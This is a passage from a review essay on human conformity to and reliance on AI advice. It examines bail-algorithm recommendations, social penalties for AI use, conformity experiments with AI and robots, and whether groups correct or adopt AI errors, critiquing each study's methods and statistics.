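Bail decisions offer a better test of whether blame changes behaviour. Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky saw a prediction of each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The predictions stayed the same, so judges who only wanted information had no reason to act differently. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that the recommendation still increased lenient decisions by about 50%. Another version of the paper puts the increase at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

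Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature behind it if a released defendant committed a crime. This is the closest evidence for the claim that AI matters by changing incentives, because the judges' information about risk did not change. But judges may also have treated the recommendation as a convenient default or as a legitimate statement of policy. Albright studied the judges' decisions but not their private views, and each judge decided alone.

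Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found no sign that judges over-rely on them. In the only randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and three studies report that judges often override them. Judges may feel free to disagree because their jobs are more secure than those of most committee members, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not test this explanation, and research on why judges override the scores is at an early stage.

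Evidence from elections gives the inference some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. However, judges who wanted to look tough on crime would have detained more of these defendants even without an algorithm.

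Overriding an algorithm more often does not always improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the same three economists found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. An organisation that removed every penalty for objecting would hear from both kinds of people.

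Making someone formally accountable may not be enough to make them check. In a 1998 study of airline pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that assigning accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, so it is unclear whether feeling accountable caused the checking or whether careful pilots felt more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, another reason to be careful with people's later accounts of why they agreed.

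### Penalties for relying on AI

Colleagues often think less of people who use AI, even though jurors may blame professionals for rejecting it. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who used AI at work expected others to consider them less competent and less motivated, and that others did. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster by the same researchers (2024), reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped write the code, although the code was identical.

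The size of the penalty seems to depend on the workplace. In 2026, the workplace software company Atlassian asked 961 US office workers to judge the same email from a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note disclosed the use of AI. Among participants who said their workplace celebrated AI, the impression that the colleague was lazy almost disappeared. This fits the idea that incentives can push either way, though workplaces that celebrate AI may differ from others in many ways.

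People also act differently when they expect a penalty. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's feedback helped decide which 30% would receive an offer of more work at double the pay. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

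The workers did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate on the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good track records did not help. They seemed to fear looking unsure of their own judgement, with good reason. When rehired workers evaluated one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on choosing accurate workers.

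The effect did not depend on money. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment with 220 people. Half were told that a researcher would review their use of AI in a short video call. The call could not affect their pay, but they used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less and were less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the incentives view, in which only jobs, pay and legal risk matter, because mild embarrassment in front of a stranger was enough to change how people used the AI.

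Almog recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice, but did not ask which answer they privately believed at the end. Some may have stuck with an answer they thought was wrong, appearing independent of an AI they privately trusted. This would be the reverse of the loan committee's problem. The freelancers could not use the AI's advice without leaving a trace, whereas a director can consult a chatbot at home unnoticed and has a reason to keep quiet about it. Almog cites a university survey by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their use of AI.

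Committee members may therefore hide their doubts about an AI system or hide how much they rely on it, depending on who is judging them. A jury or regulator reviewing a failed decision may ask why a member ignored the system, while colleagues in the meeting may wonder whether that member can think independently. A member who worries about both can agree with the AI and present its conclusion as their own.

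## Do people who go along with AI privately disagree?

Someone who drops their own answer and adopts an AI system's may have changed their mind, or may still think the AI is wrong. Many of those who go along should still disagree in private if AI backing makes people hide their doubts, but few should if people follow AI because they believe it. Most experiments on this question give one person AI advice that conflicts with their own judgement. A complete test would record what the person thinks before the advice and what they say and privately think after it, but researchers rarely record all three.

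A switch to the AI's answer doesn't by itself show whether someone privately agrees with it. In the model behind the freelancer experiment described earlier, Almog assumes that people who care only about accuracy switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If they also gain something by relying on the AI, they sometimes switch even when they are more likely to be right. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, as it was in that experiment, and contradicting it feels as bad as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. People will then give up any answer they are less than 95% sure of. Someone who was 70% sure would have switched for accuracy alone, but someone who was 90% sure is submitting an answer they think is probably wrong. Hidden disagreement should therefore be easiest to detect on tasks so simple that people have no good reason to doubt themselves.

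### Wrong advice on easy tasks

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid jobs online, classified simple images with the help of AI recommendations. Although the workers could do this perfectly without help, a substantial share followed recommendations that were clearly wrong.

The rates come from *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier version of the research that was presented at a management conference and covered three studies and 1,085 workers. Workers followed the wrong advice on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, compared with 36.8% in Asch's main experiment. They were also more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from people. The first version, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), had already found that advice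 labelled as coming from AI was highly persuasive, even compared with advice labelled as coming from a crowd. However, the crowd was only a label on a screen, and nobody was present to watch workers disagree, so the comparison does not show that a machine puts more pressure on people than colleagues in the same room do.

The argument that these workers privately disagreed depends on how easy the images were. If people can classify an image perfectly on their own, those who give the AI's wrong answer presumably know it is wrong. But a worker who wants to finish quickly may accept the recommendation after barely glancing at the image, without forming a judgement of their own. A worker may also suspect that whoever is paying for the job will treat the AI's answer as correct.

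Liel and Zalmanson's main evidence for social pressure is that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI "partially mediated" the over-reliance, meaning that differences in reported discomfort statistically accounted for some of it. This kind of analysis multiplies two estimates. For example, if an experimental change raises discomfort by half a point on a rating scale, and people follow the AI 8 percentage points more often for each point of discomfort, the estimated effect through discomfort is 4 percentage points.

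Random assignment can make the first estimate trustworthy, because apart from the change itself, the groups then differ only by chance. The second estimate lacks this protection because workers weren't randomly assigned to feel uncomfortable. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers are unsure of their eyesight. Of these 40, half feel uncomfortable about disagreeing, and 40% follow the AI whether or not they feel uncomfortable. Of the 60 confident workers, 10% feel uncomfortable and 5% follow the AI, again regardless of discomfort. Overall, 32% of the uncomfortable workers then follow the AI, compared with 14% of the others, even though discomfort has no effect on whether anyone follows it.

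After submitting an answer they knew was wrong, workers may also report discomfort because it explains what they did. Discomfort is not always social either, since contradicting a source that might be right is unpleasant for anyone who cares about being right. A stronger test would randomly vary the discomfort, for example by making half the workers confirm each disagreement with the AI, although the extra step might also make them look at the image again.

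Workers followed the AI's wrong advice less often when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Higher stakes do not make an AI less accurate, so they give someone who sincerely trusts it no direct reason to reject its advice. The result is therefore weak evidence against the explanation that workers followed the advice because they firmly believed the AI. It does not show whether they privately disagreed or were careless, because higher stakes give people a reason both to tolerate the discomfort of disagreeing and to check more carefully.

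### Spoken and written answers

One experiment compared what people said with what they wrote down. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people in Russia to judge 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railcar that would kill five others. The researchers, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, randomly assigned participants to four groups, including a control group that answered without outside influence.

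In the second group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates and always spoke after four of them and before the other two. Participants in the other two groups believed they were hearing an autonomous AI system, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. One version of the "AI" gave only its answers, and the other added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the confederates or the AI gave answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. After speaking, participants entered their own answer on an individual form.

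| Source of influence | Average deviation score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed sharply from written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI that gave reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI that gave only answers | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The deviation scores suggest that an AI that gave reasons influenced people almost as much as a human majority did. But people who faced the human majority often wrote something different from what they had said, which is consistent with preference falsification, whereas people who heard the AI's reasons nearly always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI had genuinely changed their moral judgements.

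The interviews fit this explanation. One participant in the human group said they feared "some kind of social punishment". Another, who had heard the AI's reasons, said it knew more about morality than they did, but felt the decision was entirely their own. Those who heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as soulless or badly trained. One of them asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

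However, the form gave participants in the AI groups very little extra privacy. No other participants were listening when they spoke, and the researchers collected both the spoken and written answers, so writing an answer hid it only from the AI. The figures of 2.6% and 0.8% therefore show that people rarely hid their disagreement from an AI system, but not whether they would hide it from colleagues who had endorsed the system. Testing that would have required a group in which several people heard the AI's reasons together and then answered in front of one another.

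The scores are less reliable than the comparison between speech and writing. The researchers describe them as deviations from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, so a low score would mean agreeing with people who had faced no influence, which is the opposite of conformity. The researchers instead treat low scores as conformity. The interviews support that interpretation, but the researchers do not report how often participants gave the same answer as the AI or the confederates.

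They also don't specify whether the scores use spoken or written answers. If the scores use spoken answers, much of the human majority's influence may have disappeared when people wrote their answers down, while the AI's remained. An AI that gave reasons would then have changed more minds than six people did, despite its slightly weaker score. If the scores use written answers, the majority swayed people strongly even in writing, and it is hard to explain why so many of their spoken answers differed from their written ones.

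The scores for the human majority and the AI with reasons may also differ more than they appear to. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had about 41 people. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.41, so the true difference could be larger than the 0.33 difference between the two versions of the AI.

The 56% figure is surprisingly high. If it covers all 18 dilemmas, the average person in the human group gave sharply different spoken and written answers on about ten, although the confederates gave unpopular answers on only 12. The researchers also do not define how far apart two answers had to be to count. The gap between 56% and 2.6% is so large that it would probably remain under a stricter count, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact number.

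The study found no sign that contradicting an AI was especially unpleasant. Participants' moods worsened slightly during the session in all four groups, including the control group, which had nobody to contradict. A general mood questionnaire could easily miss a brief moment of discomfort, so this result does not refute Liel and Zalmanson, but it suggests that any such discomfort was modest compared with the unpleasantness of deciding who should die.

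### When several AIs agree

If one AI exerts little pressure, a unanimous group of them might exert more. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 online participants in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

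Adding AIs did not consistently make people rely on them more. Going from one AI to three improved accuracy on the income and dating tasks, but going to five did not improve it further. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows the results for panels of three.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2 to 1 majority | Kept a correct answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a correct answer when a 2 to 1 majority was wrong |
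|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

These figures resemble Asch's finding that a single ally makes a majority much easier to resist. But unanimity is also evidence, so people can respond to it without feeling any pressure. Suppose that a participant is right 64% of the time, the average before advice, and that everyone's errors are independent. If all three AIs disagree with the participant, they have an 88% chance of being right. If only two disagree, those two have a 57% chance. A participant who cared only about accuracy would therefore have good reason to follow the unanimous panel and to hesitate over the divided one.

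Assuming that the models were independent is too generous. The researchers built all the models for a task from the same 500 cases, so the models probably shared some mistakes. Participants who treated three similar models as three separate experts would have sincerely believed them and followed them too often.

A dissenting AI also made people less willing to accept good advice. When the majority was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, participants on the income task switched 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. It did not significantly increase how often people held on to correct answers. A dissenting AI therefore seems to make people trust the advice less in general, without helping them tell good advice from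 bad.

Tsuchiya and Baba believe both kinds of influence were at work. Some participants described feeling pressured, and one wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along." But when the researchers asked participants whether the AI had felt pushy or put pressure on them, average answers in every condition were between about 1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

They also checked whether people who felt more pressure switched more often, and found that they did in two of the twelve combinations of task and panel. With twelve independent tests, chance alone would produce at least two such results about 12% of the time. Even a real correlation would have the same weakness as Liel and Zalmanson's discomfort measure, because people who switched a lot may have concluded afterwards that they had been under pressure. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made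 no difference to how much people relied on them, although one participant thought an AI called William "felt a bit pushy".

The experiment recorded private judgement before the advice, which is better than inferring it from an easy task. But the final answer served as both public statement and private judgement, so a participant who gave in while still disagreeing would look the same as one who was persuaded. After unanimous advice, average confidence rose on all three tasks, for example from 3.90 to 4.41 out of 6 on the income task. This is some evidence of persuasion, since people who submitted answers they disbelieved should have been less confident in them. However, the averages include everyone who had agreed with the AIs from the start and so had good reason to feel more confident. The ratings of those who switched would be more informative.

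### Second opinions from people

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found little sign that a dissenting human helps more than a dissenting machine, although one might expect this because only a human can offer solidarity. In their first experiment, 428 crowd-workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the recommendation of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20, and some also saw the judgement of a peer, another crowd-worker who had read the reviews without seeing the AI's advice. The rates below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for a typical participant and review. The ranges cover peers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

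| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A dissenting peer reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. In a second experiment with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another worker and told others that the same opinions came from a second AI. The label made no significant difference. If participants had valued the dissenter as an ally, a fellow worker should have influenced them more than another AI. The simplest explanation is that they used the second opinion as evidence about whether the first AI was right, although a stranger's answer on a screen may offer too little companionship to test the effect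 of an ally properly.

More surprisingly, a peer who agreed with the AI did not make people more likely to follow it. When the AI was wrong, people whose peer agreed with it followed it less than people who saw no second opinion. Perhaps the same peers had made people doubt the AI by disagreeing with it on other reviews. The result fits poorly with the suggestion that an AI recommendation works like an extra vote, because the AI and the peer formed a majority of two against the participant, yet their agreement added no measurable pressure.

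Lu and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, so their measure of over-reliance includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. It probably also includes many who hardly read the reviews. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, so reading all 20 at an ordinary speed would take more than 20 minutes, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in just under three minutes. Someone who follows an AI after a few seconds with a long text is much more likely to have failed to check the advice than to be hiding a doubt.

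A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants decide when to see a peer's opinion. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance on the AI fell without an increase in under-reliance, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. The participants who asked did so by choice, so they may have differed from the others in how carefully they worked.

### Majorities of robots

Before language models could argue a case, researchers used robots to test whether people conform to a majority of machines. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's line task with 60 adults. Some answered alone, some after three human confederates and some after three small humanoid robots. Wrong answers from the human confederates made the adults less accurate, but wrong answers from the robots had no detectable effect. An earlier experiment by Brandstetter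 and colleagues with four robots had produced the same result. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. On trials where the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

Participants in these experiments answered aloud, so the researchers recorded public statements and inferred private judgements from the answers of people who were alone. This hardly matters for the adults, because people who do not go along with the robots in public have no disagreement to hide. However, with only 20 adults in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

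Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the line task was too easy for robots to influence anyone. They had 30 people play a card game with three robots, in which players picked the picture that best matched a word and there was no obvious answer. Players chose a card on their own tablet, and half of them then saw how many robots had chosen each card. Everyone then made a final choice, which a shared screen displayed with their name. When the robots had all picked the same card and the player had picked a different one, people who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not.

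At the start of the game, players switched about as often as Asch's subjects had conformed, but many stopped after the robots got an answer wrong. This suggests that they had mostly been treating the robots as a source of information, since a fear of standing out would not disappear just because the group had made a mistake. But players made their final choice in public, and the researchers did not ask for another private one, so some may have switched without changing their minds. A later study with 63 participants, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues), tried to separate the two kinds of influence. According to its subtitle, robots cause both.

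Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers found that people conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. Studies that use on-screen text might therefore understate the influence of an AI system that speaks in meetings.

All these experiments tested people alone, which limits what they can show about committees. A lone participant may feel uncomfortable contradicting a machine, and some people apparently do. But they have no colleagues to mislead, no chair to offend and no group whose opinions they could misjudge. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) make a related objection to the robot experiments in *Adults still can't resist*. They argue that a robot is more likely to be in a minority among people than to join other robots against one person, and they conclude that a robot can induce normative conformity.

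Vollmer and colleagues also point out that robots usually belong to someone and may act as proxies for that person's influence. The children in their study might have been deferring to the adult experimenter who brought in the robots. Committee members might similarly defer to a chair who brings in an AI, but an experiment without a chair cannot detect this.

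## Do groups correct AI errors or adopt them?

Because any member might notice an AI system's mistake, a committee should catch more mistakes than one person would, as long as members look for them, mention them and convince the others. It could catch fewer if members leave the checking to one another or use the AI to settle their disagreements. Only a few experiments have given groups and individuals the same machine advice, and their results conflict.

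### Two-person crews

One of the earliest comparisons extended the flight-simulator research on automation bias to pairs. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Each student or pair flew four simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

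On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka et al. (2000) report the same result in the journal article *Automation bias and errors*.

A second person should have helped more than this. If two people each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected such a large improvement. The events were not hard to spot. In a related experiment, students working alone with only the instruments missed an average of 0.18 of six such events.

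The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and also worked through 75 multiplication problems. Each may have relied on the other to keep watch. Skitka cites an experiment in which people spotting flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups as alone. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into a shared task *social loafing*.

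Training reduced commission errors, in which crews followed the aid's wrong instructions, but both accounts of the experiment report that it did not reduce omission errors. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others were told that they must. A third set also learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. These crews followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could check and 3.31 for crews told they must. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no significant effect.

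A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, whereas a missing warning does not. A committee that learns about automation bias might therefore examine the reasons in an AI recommendation more closely but still overlook a risk the AI left out.

The simulator recorded only what the crew did, and the experiment did not measure private judgements or what crew members believed about each other. A co-pilot who saw a gauge contradict the aid and said nothing would have looked the same as one who never checked the gauge.

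### Chat groups predicting reoffending

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which preceded their devil's advocate experiment, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups on the same task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. After some people dropped out, 49 groups had three members and 43 had two. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and previous offences, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several US states have used.

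Everyone first practised alone on eight defendants and learned what had happened in each case. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, and the average participant did equally well. Participants then judged six more defendants, drawn from a pool of 30, without feedback. COMPAS was correct for 57% of the defendants in that pool. Group members discussed each case by text, using animal avatars instead of names. They could not move on until they had all selected the same prediction.

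| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Matched COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Matched COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups gained about as much from following good advice more often as they lost from following bad advice more often. Greater reliance is harmful only when the tool is poor. If people had responded the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, groups would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals.

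Twenty-two of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to groups that did not form in time, so the comparison was not perfectly random. This probably matters little, since people in the two conditions had performed similarly in the practice round.

Much of COMPAS's influence did not depend on working in a group. In a pilot study, people who did not see its predictions matched them 42% of the time, while people who saw them and worked alone matched them 60% of the time. Working in a group added another 13 percentage points, which social pressure might explain.

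The chat logs contain some other possible explanations. COMPAS's prediction was the first message in every chatroom, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some members cited it to support their own opinion, and others repeated it to remind the group. Some groups never mentioned it. When members could not agree, they sometimes used the prediction as a tiebreaker. One group discussed a man charged with stealing a car. One member leaned towards predicting that he would reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member was unsure and accepted the others' decision.

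Another group overruled the tool. The first person to speak thought the case "could go either way" and noted that the tool predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two went along with that. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the tool's advice when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone feels strongly that it is wrong. This would fit the finding that group members were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's advice (4.09 compared with 3.81 out of 5).

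They also suggest that members who kept repeating the tool's prediction may have seemed to defend its authority, which could have pressured the others to agree. This explanation is closest to the view that AI backing makes members hide their doubts, but the experiment did not test it. Groups also showed little sign of using the tool as an excuse. Members gave it more credit than individuals did for correct decisions but did not blame it significantly more for wrong ones.

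Groups did narrow the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were right about Black defendants 48.4% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than about White defendants. For groups, the gap was only 1.8 points, even though they relied more than individuals on a tool that wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. But groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other two main measures of fairness.

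Groups whose members thought differently relied on the tool less. The researchers classified members by how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had affected their predictions in an earlier session without AI. A group counted as highly diverse if even its two most similar members differed sharply. These groups matched COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, but they were no more accurate. Only 13 of the 92 groups qualified, and small groups could qualify more easily, because a group of two needs only one pair of members who differ sharply and a group of three needs three. The result may partly reflect group size, and the researchers warn against reading too much into it.

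### How the rules of a group can increase reliance

The groups' greater reliance on COMPAS might look like evidence that members suppressed their doubts, but ordinary voting and tiebreaking could produce it too. Suppose that each group member initially leans towards the tool's prediction 60% of the time, as the individuals did, and independently of the other members. A group of three that follows its majority will match the tool in

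0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%

of cases. A group of two that uses the tool to settle every disagreement will match it unless both members lean the other way, which gives

1 − 0.4² = 84%

With 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two, the average is 74%, almost exactly what Chiang and colleagues observed. By the same calculation, groups would follow the tool 77% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, close to the observed 76% and 68%.

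Although nobody in this calculation hides an opinion, in about six in ten of the decisions that match the tool, one member initially leaned the other way. A private poll would find many of these disagreements, even if the members had discussed them openly. Their final votes would not be preference falsification either, because the experiment required everyone to select the same answer.

A close fit does not prove that the groups worked this way. Members looking at the same defendant will not form their opinions independently, and groups of three sometimes used the tool as a tiebreaker too. Under this explanation, the highly diverse groups should have followed the tool more, because they would have disagreed and needed a tiebreaker more often, but they followed it less.

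Chiang and colleagues recorded each group's agreed prediction and each member's confidence in it. They did not ask members for a private prediction about the same defendant before or after the discussion, or for an estimate of what the others thought. When groups followed the tool's wrong advice, their members were not significantly less confident than individuals who did the same. Widespread hidden doubts would probably have lowered members' confidence, so this result is weak evidence that such doubts were not widespread.

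### Student teams solving puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that teams resisted wrong advice better than individuals did. They gave Italian master's students 19 logic puzzles and answers from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written the answers in advance, 13 right and six wrong, and made the first nine correct to build trust.

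Twenty-two students worked alone with the AI and the rest worked in teams of four. Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately and rate their confidence. Those working alone then saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. Some teams then saw the AI's answer and discussed it for two minutes. Other teams talked for a minute, gave a first team answer, and then had another minute to consider the AI's answer.

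The teams showed significantly less automation bias than the individuals, meaning they were less likely to abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Individuals finished with 69% of the puzzles right, almost the same as the AI's 68%. Both kinds of team did better, but their lead over the AI was not statistically significant.

Part of the teams' resistance may come from how the researchers defined a first answer. For a team, it was either the members' private answers combined and weighted by confidence, or the answer the team agreed on before seeing the AI's. Because a team's first answer could reflect several people's judgment, teams had better reason than individuals to keep it when the AI's answer differed, even if they thought no more critically about the AI's answer.

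Seeing the AI before or after the discussion also made a difference:

| Puzzles answered correctly | AI before discussion | Discussion before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members' private answers combined | 58% | 50% |
| After discussion without the AI | – | 58% |
| Final team answer | 79% | 75% |

Teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer relied on it less. They were less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes but more likely to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that talking first may have entrenched the team's opinion and led members to dismiss the AI. A simpler explanation is that these teams had only half as long to consider the AI's answer.

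The final scores are weak evidence about which order is better. The teams that saw the AI first started 8 percentage points ahead and finished 4 ahead, so the teams that talked first improved more. Even if every puzzle counted as an independent test, a 95% confidence interval for the final difference would run from about 10 points in favour of talking first to 18 points in favour of seeing the AI first.

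The number of teams is also unclear. The article reports six, which fits its total of 46 students. But its statistical tests imply 57 puzzle results for teams that saw the AI first and 76 for teams that talked first. At 19 puzzles per team, that is three teams and four teams, or seven in total. The reported averages of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per team also fit seven teams and cannot come from six. However, seven teams of four and 22 individuals would make 50 students, not 46. With only six or seven teams, one unusually good or bad team could have changed the comparison between the two orders.

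The results from teams that talked first do not support Natali and colleagues' conclusion that talking to peers improved performance more than anything else did. Across those teams, discussion reduced the number of errors from 38 to 32, and the stage with the AI reduced it to 19. The second stage included another minute of discussion, so not all of that improvement came from the AI, but it was about twice as large as the improvement from discussion alone.

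This experiment recorded members' private judgements before they saw the AI's answer or heard one another's views, and then recorded the team's public answer. It did not record what members privately thought at the end, so the results cannot show whether any student still disagreed with the team's answer.

### When members know different things

In these experiments, everyone in a group could see the same information. But committee members often know different things, and sharing that knowledge is one of the main reasons to meet. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in the 1980s. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts make the wrong option look best, and members can identify the right one only by combining what they know. A majority vote or an average of members' opinions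 is therefore not enough, as *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, used such a task with 81 teams of students in Germany. Each team chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate was called Gamma, but the facts given to each person favoured the others:

| Facts available | Gamma | Each of the other three candidates |
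|---|---|---|
| To one person | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| To the whole team | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Some teams had no AI, while others could consult Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, during a face-to-face discussion. In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended Gamma, the correct candidate. In the other, Alex took the place of a third team member, had only that person's facts, and recommended one of the wrong candidates. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

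| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25, with three people each | 28, with three people each | 28, with two people each |
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Share of unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The teams accepted right recommendations from the AI about twice as often as wrong ones. But after rejecting a wrong recommendation, a team still had to find the one right candidate among the remaining three. Teams with the partly informed AI did no better than teams without one, and only a little better than chance.

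These teams talked more than the others and more often asked Alex to repeat its facts, but they tended to return to the candidates they had preferred at the start. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one person had privately favoured Gamma before the discussion. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted Alex's facts because no human colleague could confirm them. Participants rated their trust in the partly informed version at 3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the fully informed one. The teams' smaller size may also have contributed to the difference, since two people have fewer facts of their own and each has only one colleague to correct them.

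This problem differs from hidden doubt. Most members who chose the wrong pilot probably believed in their choice because the facts they had received supported it, so a private poll would have found sincere agreement. The useful information was what members had not mentioned or had given too little weight, like the loan committee member's knowledge of the applicant's troubled customer.

Zercher and colleagues recorded private preferences before the discussion and the team's decision after it. They did not report members' private preferences after the discussion or their beliefs about what others preferred. It is unclear how many people who accepted Alex's recommendation of Gamma had changed their minds and how many had stopped arguing. The experiment compared teams only with other teams, so it cannot show whether someone working alone would have used the same advice better.

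### Why the results differ

Groups relied more on COMPAS than individuals did, while student teams relied less on the puzzle-solving AI. Differences in AI accuracy do not easily explain this contrast. The puzzle-solving AI was more accurate and beat the teams' first answers by at least 10 percentage points, so if accuracy were the explanation, the student teams should have relied more on their AI.

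The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every time a group gave the same wrong answer as the AI, even if its members would have made that mistake without it. Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which a team abandoned an initially correct answer. A group that agreed with the AI's mistake from the start would therefore count toward over-reliance in the first study but not toward automation bias in the second.

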